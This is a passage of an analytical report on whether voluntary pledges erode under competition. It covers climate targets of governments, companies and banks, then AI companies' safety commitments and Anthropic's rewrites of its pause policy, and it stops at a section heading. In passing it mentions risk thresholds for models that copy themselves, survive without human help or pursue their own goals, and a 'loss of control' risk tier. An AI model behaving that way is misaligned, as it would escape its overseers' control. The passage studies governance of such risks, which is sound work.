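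The European result is less reassuring than it sounds. Carbon prices were low for much of the period, and the EU gave free allowances to industries that faced foreign competition, precisely because it feared that they would leave. The fear of competition had already weakened the policy before any factory could move. A study of trade flows would record this as an absence of leakage, though it is closer to what the erosion view describes than a factory moving abroad would be. (Border carbon charges are an attempt to remove the need for such exemptions.)

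### What insiders expected

In 2022 David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg published a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. Respondents rated how ambitious countries' pledges were, given each country's economic strength, and how likely governments were to keep them (Clark, *Will Paris Succeed?*). Europe came first on both questions. The United States and Brazil were rated least likely to keep their pledges.

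The researchers found that more ambitious pledges were more credible, although they had expected the opposite, Dannenberg told Inside Climate News in *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*. In Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement*, the researchers report that the quality of a country's political institutions predicted its credibility, while its dependence on fossil fuel income and its exposure to climate damage did not.

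This is some evidence against the erosion view, under which the countries with the most to lose should make the least credible pledges. But income from fossil fuels only roughly measures pressure from foreign rivals. The survey also measured opinions rather than results, and respondents who thought well of a government may have rated it highly on both questions. They finished the survey in 2020, during Trump's first term, and Inside Climate News quotes Lumkowsky as saying that the US rating might have risen afterwards. The second US withdrawal suggests that respondents were right to doubt the country's pledge. Victor blamed the rating on American policy changing with each president, which is more a problem of domestic politics than of competition.

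### Cheap solar power and the credit for progress

Carbon Brief reports that global emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. These averages combine very different national records. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. Preliminary data in Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action* show that emissions in 2025 rose in China, the United States and Indonesia and fell in India, Russia and the EU. Russia is not known for its climate policy, so whether a country's emissions rose or fell is a poor guide to whether it meant its pledge.

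Much of the progress since 2015 seems to come from cheap clean energy. Solar power has spread seven times faster than forecasters expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and total renewable capacity has grown three times faster than expected, according to Renewable Matter. Most countries had published their first pledges before the Paris conference, so forecasters could take them into account. If forecasters did so, countries keeping those pledges can't explain why solar power outgrew the forecasts by so much. Falling costs are the likelier explanation, since they gave governments and power companies a reason to build solar farms regardless of any pledge.

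That favours the view that pledges mostly record what countries would do anyway, though it does not explain why solar power became cheap. Germany subsidised it heavily from 2000 and Chinese manufacturers then expanded production, so public policy played a large part. This fits Hale's account of early action. But Germany's subsidies began 15 years before the Paris Agreement, and China had industrial reasons to build the factories. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Some governments may have adopted those policies to meet their pledges, but no study has separated the effect of pledges from that of falling costs.

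## Have companies and banks kept their climate pledges?

A company can drop a climate target more quietly than a government can, because no treaty requires it to report the result. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. More than three times as many companies stopped reporting on their targets as reported missing them.

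| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before meeting it | 320 | 30.7% |

The companies reported their own progress to CDP, a non-profit organisation that collects climate data. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

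The real failure rate is probably well above 8.5%. Some of the vanished targets were for total emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could check them against the companies' later data. They found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets vanished, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28%, would have missed their targets. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020. But some companies had replaced the old target with a more demanding one for a later year, and the companies whose targets vanished cut emissions, as a group, about as fast as those that reported success.

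When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the climate target it had set for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set new goals of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

Companies were more likely to stop reporting on their targets where the targets were hard to meet or scrutiny was greater. In high-emitting industries, 56% of companies met their targets, compared with 70% in other industries. Only two energy companies reported missing their targets, but about 39% of energy companies stopped reporting. Companies also stopped reporting more often in countries with carbon prices or compulsory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it publicly.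 This fits the erosion view's prediction that companies will quietly stop keeping their pledges before they withdraw them, but competition may not be the cause, since a steelmaker's target is expensive to meet whether or not it has rivals.

### What a missed target costs

The press covered three of the 88 failures and none of the 320 disappearances. All three companies (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan) had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Only a third of the failed companies that published a report did this. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices over the three days around the news, or in environmental ratings, press sentiment or shareholder proposals afterwards.

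A sample of 88 may be too small to detect a small penalty. Around the time of the articles about their failures, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2%, relative to their expected returns. Two cases can't show that the articles caused the falls, but if they did, investors penalized the companies that were honest.

Announcing a climate target tended to bring companies better press and higher environmental ratings, and most companies that broke their pledges seem to have lost almost nothing by doing so.

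### Net-zero targets

Companies have since shifted to longer-term pledges. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, find that of 1,972 large companies in 2024, 1,236 had a long-term net-zero target, up from 70 in 2019. Most of the targets are for 2050, so it is too early to say whether companies have kept them.

Dietz and Hastreiter asked instead whether companies' emissions trends changed after they made the promise. They matched companies that adopted a target with similar companies that had none, and compared the two groups before and after adoption. They used emissions data on about 1,600 companies from 2015 to 2023 and more careful measurements of about 200. Adopters' emissions generally fell a little relative to the others', but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a gradual cut from no cut.

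Some adopters did improve their more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before they announced the target. Companies with stronger climate management were also more likely to adopt a target. Both findings suggest that a target is often one step in a plan already under way. A company might also reasonably wait for cheaper technology before making deep cuts, but waiting adds to warming even if the company reaches zero on time, because temperature depends on total emissions over time.

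Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that the number of net-zero targets was still growing and that rollbacks were the exception. But counting announced targets would not detect pledges that lapse silently, as many did in 2020.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The banks' retreat was much more public. When the alliance began in April 2021, its members agreed to set targets for their most polluting sectors within 18 months, report on progress, and have an outside body validate the targets within four years. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) describes the alliance as among the strictest climate initiatives for banks, though it was unclear whether a bank would face any sanction for missing its targets.

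In 2022, long before the large US banks left the Net Zero Banking Alliance, several threatened to quit over stricter enforcement, and the alliance responded that it would impose no additional requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. That autumn, 14 Republican state attorneys general began investigating the six largest US banks over allegations that alliance members had blocked credit to oil companies, ESG Dive reported. Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, and Republican politicians warned that a joint promise to finance less fossil fuel could amount to such an agreement.

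Texas threatened banks more directly. A state law forbids public bodies from signing contracts with companies that boycott the oil and gas industries, and in October 2023 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, began reviewing whether the law applied to alliance members. A bank that failed the review could lose the right to underwrite government bonds in Texas, according to The Bond Buyer's *Two more banks under Texas review quit climate group*.

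Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed, and JPMorgan was the last of the six to leave, on 7 January. Paxton closed his review of Wells Fargo after it left, and announced the end of the other reviews within hours of JPMorgan's exit. The banks mostly avoided giving a reason, and none cited the political campaign, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*.

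The timing and the Texas reviews make politics the most likely explanation. Competition may have mattered too, since a bank that stayed risked losing Texas bond business to one that left, but the state had created that disadvantage. JPMorgan had also become more wary of such promises before the election. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote in his 2024 letter to shareholders that the bank would use the word "commitment" "much more reservedly".

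Five leading Canadian banks left the Net Zero Banking Alliance within weeks. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen its rules. GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that the old guidelines said banks "shall" set targets, while the new ones only "recommended" doing so. The goal also changed from limiting warming to 1.5°C to keeping it well below 2°C, "striving for 1.5". More than 80% of members voted, and 90% of the votes were in favour. *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target* (Furness, 2025) reports that the alliance's chair said the change reflected the slow pace of the real economy. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left because it considered the new rules too weak.

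The looser rules did not hold the alliance together. Three large European banks left that summer, each with a different explanation:

- HSBC, in July, said the alliance had helped banks set their first targets and that it now had that foundation in place.
- Barclays, on 1 August, said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition", as Argus Media reported.
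- UBS (2025), on 7 August, cited an annual assessment of its memberships.

Barclays' explanation comes closest to the chain reaction that the erosion view predicts, because Barclays gave other banks' exits as the reason for its own. But it said the alliance had become less useful, not that Barclays was losing business to the banks that had left.

On 27 August 2025, the alliance paused its work and asked its members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. UNEP FI, the UN body that hosted it, still publishes guides to setting targets for sectors such as shipping and aviation, and released new ones in 2026. It credits these resources with helping almost 150 banks set more than 500 sector targets, but no bank now has to follow the guidance.

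### Asset managers and insurers

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members invest other people's money, survived with a weaker pledge. It suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after losing BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. BlackRock told clients that its membership had led to legal inquiries from public officials. That October the initiative stopped asking members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) quotes the initiative's explanation that the change reflected "jurisdictional realities" and would suit a wider range of markets.

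The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative relaunched on 25 February 2026 with more than 250 signatories and seven required actions instead of ten (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2026). ESG Dive found that few signatories are American. Under the new statement, what signatories can do depends on their clients, government policy and other companies, so the pledge has eroded through added conditions. The statement also requires every signatory to publish a plan for carrying out its commitments, and earlier targets remain in force unless a signatory asks for a review. Members can therefore promise less than before, but the published plans may make it easier for outsiders to see what they are doing.

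The insurers' alliance, which began in 2021, broke up first. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying that insurers had little room to pursue climate goals together without material antitrust risks. That May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members, and AXA, Allianz and several others left within weeks. The UN Environment Programme closed the alliance in April 2024 and replaced it with a discussion forum that does not require members to set targets.

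This episode strengthens the case that antitrust pressure mattered, because it came well before the 2024 election and an insurer gave antitrust risk as its reason. It also complicates the view that pledges build cooperation. Companies worried about losing business to less careful rivals would want to act together, but doing so exposes them to antitrust cases. AI developers could face the same problem.

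### Did the banks' promises change their lending?

The effect of the banking alliance's collapse depends on what membership had changed. Sastry and colleagues used the European Central Bank's register of company loans above €25,000 to compare lending from 2018 to 2023 by 34 banking groups that joined the alliance and 297 that did not. Members had average assets of €446 billion, against about €30 billion for non-members. Before the alliance began, members also lent a larger share of their money to mining, which here includes oil, gas and coal.

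Alliance members cut lending to their targeted sectors by 20% after 2018, but banks outside the alliance cut theirs by the same amount, according to The Japan Times (2024). Looking only at members' lending before and after would have made the alliance look successful.

Lending may also have fallen only because companies wanted to borrow less. Sastry and colleagues therefore compared members with other banks lending to the same companies, to test whether members pulled back more from borrowers in their targeted sectors. After joining, members' lending to those sectors rose by about 1.2% relative to the comparison group, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out a cut of more than 2.7%. Members were also slightly more likely to take on new borrowers in those sectors and did not significantly increase their share of finance for renewable power.

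The study also found no sign that member banks changed their clients' behavior, though banks often argue that they can do more good by keeping polluting clients and pressing them to change. Companies whose main lender had joined were no more likely to set a validated climate target. Among 844 companies covered by the EU's emissions trading system, those borrowing mainly from members showed no significant fall in emissions. This last test was less precise and could have missed a cut of about 7%.

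Membership did coincide with a rise of more than half a notch in banks' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. The comparison included only members, so a general rise in banks' ratings could explain some of the improvement.

By contrast, *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2026) found that banks with climate commitments did shift syndicated loans, which several banks make together to a large borrower, away from high-emitting companies. Those companies borrowed and invested less and became smaller, but their later emissions did not fall. Syndicated loans make up less than 15% of the portfolios in the European study, so banks may have changed their most visible loans more than the rest.

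Neither study found that the commitments reduced borrowers' emissions. This strongly supports the view that pledges mostly record what firms would have done anyway, at least for the first two years or so after most of these banks joined. The departures of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have removed little restraint. The European data end before those departures, so they can't show whether the banks that left went on to lend more freely.

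### Oil producers and technology companies

Oil companies had to sacrifice more to keep their pledges, and two of the largest rewrote theirs. Google and Microsoft left their main targets in place while their emissions grew.

| Company | Original target | What happened | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Cut oil and gas output 40% by 2030, from 2019 | Reduced to 25% in 2023; replaced in 2025 by a plan to increase output | Slower energy transition and the need for better returns |
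| Shell | Cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, from 2016 | In 2024, changed to 15–20% by 2030, with no 2035 target | Uncertainty about the pace of the transition, and a plan to sell less electricity |
| Google | Halve emissions by 2030, from 2019 | Emissions 48% higher by 2023 | Data centres' electricity use and suppliers' emissions |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | Emissions 23% above 2020 in its 2024 financial year | Growth of AI and cloud computing |

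BP's retreat is the best corporate evidence that competition can erode a climate pledge. Rivals' higher returns put pressure on BP's management through its investors. BP's shares had lagged behind those of ExxonMobil and Chevron, which had never promised to shrink their oil business, and the activist investor Elliott Management had bought a large stake shortly before the 2025 change. Murray Auchincloss, then BP's chief executive, said the company had gone "too far, too fast".

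Oil prices complicate this account. BP made its promise in August 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand and producing less oil looked cheap. Prices rose steeply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so keeping the promise would have become expensive even if every other oil company had made the same one.

Shell had earlier kept a promise in a way that did little for the climate. In 2021 it expected its oil output to fall by 1–2% a year. It then sold its Texas shale fields to ConocoPhillips, which kept producing oil from them. In 2023 Shell announced that it had already achieved the planned reduction and would hold output steady. Its main target was also for carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of energy sold, which can fall while total emissions rise.

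Google and Microsoft set their climate targets before the AI boom. Google would have had to cut its emissions by two-thirds from their 2023 level to meet its 2030 goal, while adding data centres to compete in AI. Microsoft's energy use rose 168%, but its emissions grew far more slowly over the same period, so its purchases of clean power probably had some effect.

Competition in AI has therefore made these climate promises harder to keep, even though neither company cited its rivals as a reason to abandon them. But emissions would have risen without competition too, because a single company would also have built more data centres to meet the demand for computing, though perhaps more slowly and with more time to find clean electricity.

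## Have AI companies done what they promised governments?

Researchers can check a bank's climate pledge by looking at its loans. AI companies leave no comparable record of how carefully they work, so anyone checking their safety pledges has to rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

The most complete check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies. Fifteen signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple did so in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

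Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed 76% of the time, but they would have agreed about half the time if each had assigned the same mix of scores at random, so a fair number of the scores were close calls. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

The commitment to protect model weights included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", which was scored as one indicator. Anthropic described tools for managing access in its safety policy but did not specifically state that these tools restricted access to the weights, so it scored zero. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored one.

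On average, companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple satisfied four (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
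| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information | 53% |
| Red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The top score is somewhat inflated because companies that make no audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which would still put this commitment first.

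Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, though some signatories develop few models of their own and may have had little to protect. The article also gives the average score as 23%, because one of its charts gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well has a good reason not to explain how, so the 17% probably understates what companies were doing. Other scores were generous. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

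The larger problem is that the study assessed companies only once, so it cannot show whether compliance eroded. A company at 60% might have been at 80% or 40% a year earlier.

### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the first group's extra two months probably explain little of the gap.

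Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. We should expect this if companies mostly pledge what they already plan to do. Among American electric utilities, too, the early joiners had invested more in pollution controls before they signed.

But six of the seven early signatories also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety information among its members and publishes guidance on meeting commitments. Those six averaged 74%, while the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. The forum may have helped its members do more, as the cooperative view would predict, or the companies that joined may already have been doing more. Membership also earned a company credit on two of the indicators for sharing information, which could account for at most seven points of the 34-point gap between members and all other companies.

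The companies competing hardest to build the best models scored highest in the ranking, which counts against the simple view that competition erodes pledges. It doesn't refute that view, because those companies also attract the most scrutiny and have the largest staffs to write documents.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to produce a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could do and to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing the risks.

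Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Did not | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

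Two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, did publish documents. IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. xAI counts as having published a framework, although it had only a draft by the deadline.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) used METR's list to report that eight of the twenty had failed to honour the commitment. Its count of twelve published frameworks dates from December 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that two of the eight, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework nearly 16 months after the deadline. It did not cover the other six. The index's previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) had listed Z.ai's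 framework as published, but this was probably a mistake, because METR's list contradicts it.

At least two signatories therefore have no framework in late 2026, and the number could still be eight. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, whose signatories agree to write a framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

None of the eight companies that failed to publish a framework is a leading developer, but neither were Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic, which all published one. The missing frameworks are therefore weak evidence that companies falling behind are the first to break their promises. Writing a framework is also a much smaller burden than delaying a model, so competition is not an obvious reason for failing to produce one.

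Companies could publish a framework without meeting the whole commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, concluded just after the deadline that most of the original sixteen had fallen short on some part of it, including Meta, which had published a framework. Later that year, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

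### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, called the model arguably the most capable any company had released. Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental", although anyone could already use the model for free.

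The card appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the release, and did not mention outside testing. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google added a reference to external testers on 28 April but did not name them.

In the Seoul text, Google had agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities" and limitations, but the text sets no deadline for doing so after a release, so Google could say that it complied on 16 April. Google had also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing its models, and a reference to unnamed testers falls well short of that.

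In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of violating its commitments (Fortune, 2025). A spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments," and said the model's testers had included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But Google gave the institute access only after releasing the model, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. The institute therefore could not have found a problem in time to stop the launch. Even this may not have been a breach, because the Seoul text asks companies to consider independent tests only "as appropriate".

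Google faced a similar complaint in 2026 after it updated Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode of Gemini. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google first said that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Model Republic infers from the timing that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean that people used the new model for seven days before Google published anything about its safety.

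The case against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is simpler. The draft framework it published for the Seoul deadline consisted largely of placeholders. The company then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The fuller framework is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline.

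That document set out how xAI "may" use thresholds and metrics to manage risk, so it did not commit the company to using them. xAI revised it on 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and states in the new version that it complies with the law. xAI met this legal deadline after missing a voluntary one by six months, though one company's timing proves little.

OpenAI's 2026 case falls on both sides of that boundary. In May it published the framework that SB 53 requires, where it said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), none of their safety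 reports gave the tiers.

The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance. It also said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices met legal requirements. OpenAI did assess the models under the older framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not assess loss of control, so the public got neither a tier nor a substitute assessment for that risk.

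OpenAI is accused of breaking a rule it wrote itself. The lapse fits poorly with the view that companies promise only what they already do, since OpenAI would have had no trouble keeping a promise that matched its existing practice under the Preparedness Framework. However, the lapse may have been a mistake by whoever drafted the document.

### Has compliance got worse?

A list of lapses can't show that AI companies have become worse at keeping their promises, because people watch the companies more closely now than they did in 2023. Showing a decline would require measuring compliance with the same promise in the same way at least two different times.

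The Future of Life Institute has assessed six signatories of the Seoul commitments twice, though only eight months apart. Between its November 2025 and July 2026 editions, its rating of how far each company had put its framework into practice improved for Meta and Google, worsened for xAI and Z.ai, and did not change for Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither decline is convincing evidence that the company's practice got worse. The institute had based xAI's earlier rating on the company's own survey answers, and xAI returned no survey in 2026. Z.ai's new rating probably corrects an error.

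The institute's overall safety grades fell for four companies and rose for one over the same months, but the grades cover far more than promises to governments.

The best evidence of decline within one company comes from combining two sources. Wang and colleagues gave Google credit for publishing safety evaluations of its best model as of December 2024. Three months later, Google released a better model without publishing any evaluations. It published them three weeks after the release, so this evidence suggests that Google became slower to report but did not stop. It is too early to measure compliance with the White House accord of September 2026.

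### Were the cheap promises kept more often?

Wang and colleagues did not estimate how demanding each promise was, but their scores allow a rough comparison between easier and harder ones. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum on safety information, which required little more than membership of a government consortium. Seven got credit for red-teaming their own models, two for testing against every risk on the White House list, and only Anthropic for having a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights.

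The scores appear to fall steadily as the promises become more burdensome, but they also fall as the promised work becomes more secret. Anyone can see that a company has joined a forum, while a programme to catch insiders works better if nobody knows the details. The scores would fall in much the same way if every company had kept all its promises but described only those it could safely make public.

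The commitment on public reporting avoids this problem, because a company that published nothing did break it. The commitment had seven parts:

| What companies promised to report | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | 16 |
| Uses to avoid | 15 |
| Suitable uses | 12 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Risks to society | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial tests | 5 |

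Every company described what its model could do, which also helps sell the model. Fewer than a third published their safety evaluations, which cost money to run and may reveal embarrassing problems. Amazon, for instance, did not publish the results of the red-teaming it said it had done.

Part of the fall comes from the mix of signatories. All five companies that published safety evaluations belong to the six-member Frontier Model Forum, and a company like Adobe had less reason to test whether its models could help someone build a weapon. Three of the forum's members published the results of adversarial tests. The same tendency appears within the forum, but it is weaker, and six companies are too few to support a strong conclusion.

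Cost also doesn't explain some of the scores. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which would have been cheap. Only seven had extended their rewards for reporting security flaws to cover AI, though such rewards are a fairly inexpensive way to find problems. Marking AI-generated images takes substantial engineering, yet companies did it more reliably than almost anything else. Six of the eight companies whose AI generates images or audio sit on the steering committee of the body that sets the main technical standard for these marks, so they were building something their rivals were building too, which is some support for the cooperative view.

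Companies did tend to do better on less demanding promises, but whether a promise helped a company sell its product or fitted a standard its rivals shared also seems to have mattered. The comparison leaves out the most demanding promises, because the White House list had nothing comparable to the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous, or to OpenAI's separate promise of a fixed share of its computing power for safety research.

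## How AI companies rewrote their promises to pause

Anthropic has kept every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so anyone can follow how its promise to pause changed.

### The 2023 promise

In September 2023 Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models that existed then. Level 3 would cover any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required stronger protection against misuse and theft than the one below. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not provide the protection its models required.

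The company planned to test early enough that it would never train a dangerous model by accident. It would test a model every three months, and also whenever the model's effective computing power (a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips) grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to flag a model at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective computing power, the tests would flag it at 10. A model that passed at 9 units would be tested again by 36, well short of 60.

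Anthropic promised to stop training if a model triggered a test before the protections were ready. Training could resume only once the protections were in place or a closer look showed that the test had been too cautious. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI could help prevent the catastrophe. It would consult governments first. Carelessness by an ordinary competitor did not justify an exception. In a footnote about how it would assign safety levels, the company wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Its stated reason was to avoid a race to the bottom.

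### The 2024 exception for careless rivals

Thirteen months later, Anthropic had moved close to the opposite view. In a new footnote, it wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. Its reason was that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

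In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The policy's changelog lists eleven notable changes from that update but omits the new exception to this commitment. Many people therefore continued to believe the promise was stricter than it was.

A second loosening came in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Two months later, it put its level 3 protections into force. The March update described two capabilities that would require level 4 protections, but left most of the detail of those protections to "a future update", so it was unclear what Anthropic would have to build to avoid a pause.

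The promise to pause itself remained in place until 2026. Under the May 2025 version, a company that could not meet the level 3 standard would first try temporary measures. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would not train any model as capable until its security was good enough.

Anthropic never had to do any of this because it met the level 3 standard on time. It says the policy made it develop better classifiers, which are programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is some evidence that the pledge changed the company's behavior, although it comes from the company itself. Anthropic also says the level 3 safeguards were manageable, so the pledge had not yet forced it to choose between safety and keeping up with rivals.

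### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The table sets it beside the two earlier texts.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic will pause training or delay release | Anthropic will "restrict model deployment and further scaling" | Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals are careful and it has yet to match them |
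| A rival is careless | No excuse, short of an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | Anthropic "cannot commit" to the strictest safeguards alone |
| Protection against theft by hostile states | To be settled later | Required once AI can dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Protection against non-state thieves and against misuse by people with basic training | Required at level 3 | Required, and in force that month | Kept, whatever rivals do |

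Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if a rival didn't have them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if other companies strengthen theirs or it has a clear lead.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. The difference is greatest for AI that could replace a top research team or dramatically speed up its work. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong case that even attackers backed by a major state, or the developer's own chief executive, could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical development work, study how its models behave, get better at finding holes in its own safeguards, and publish what it learns.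 This plan lists tasks rather than the results Anthropic recommends, so the company could complete every task and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

The new text is firmer in one respect. The 2024 exception would have let Anthropic lower even its level 3 protections if a rival was careless enough. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever anyone else does, although it keeps the right to change the specifics.

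Anthropic also gave up some lesser commitments. The old policy had a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had made the risk of the model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. The new policy drops that threshold and no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund could find no explanation for the removal of these weapons.

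### A roadmap and risk reports

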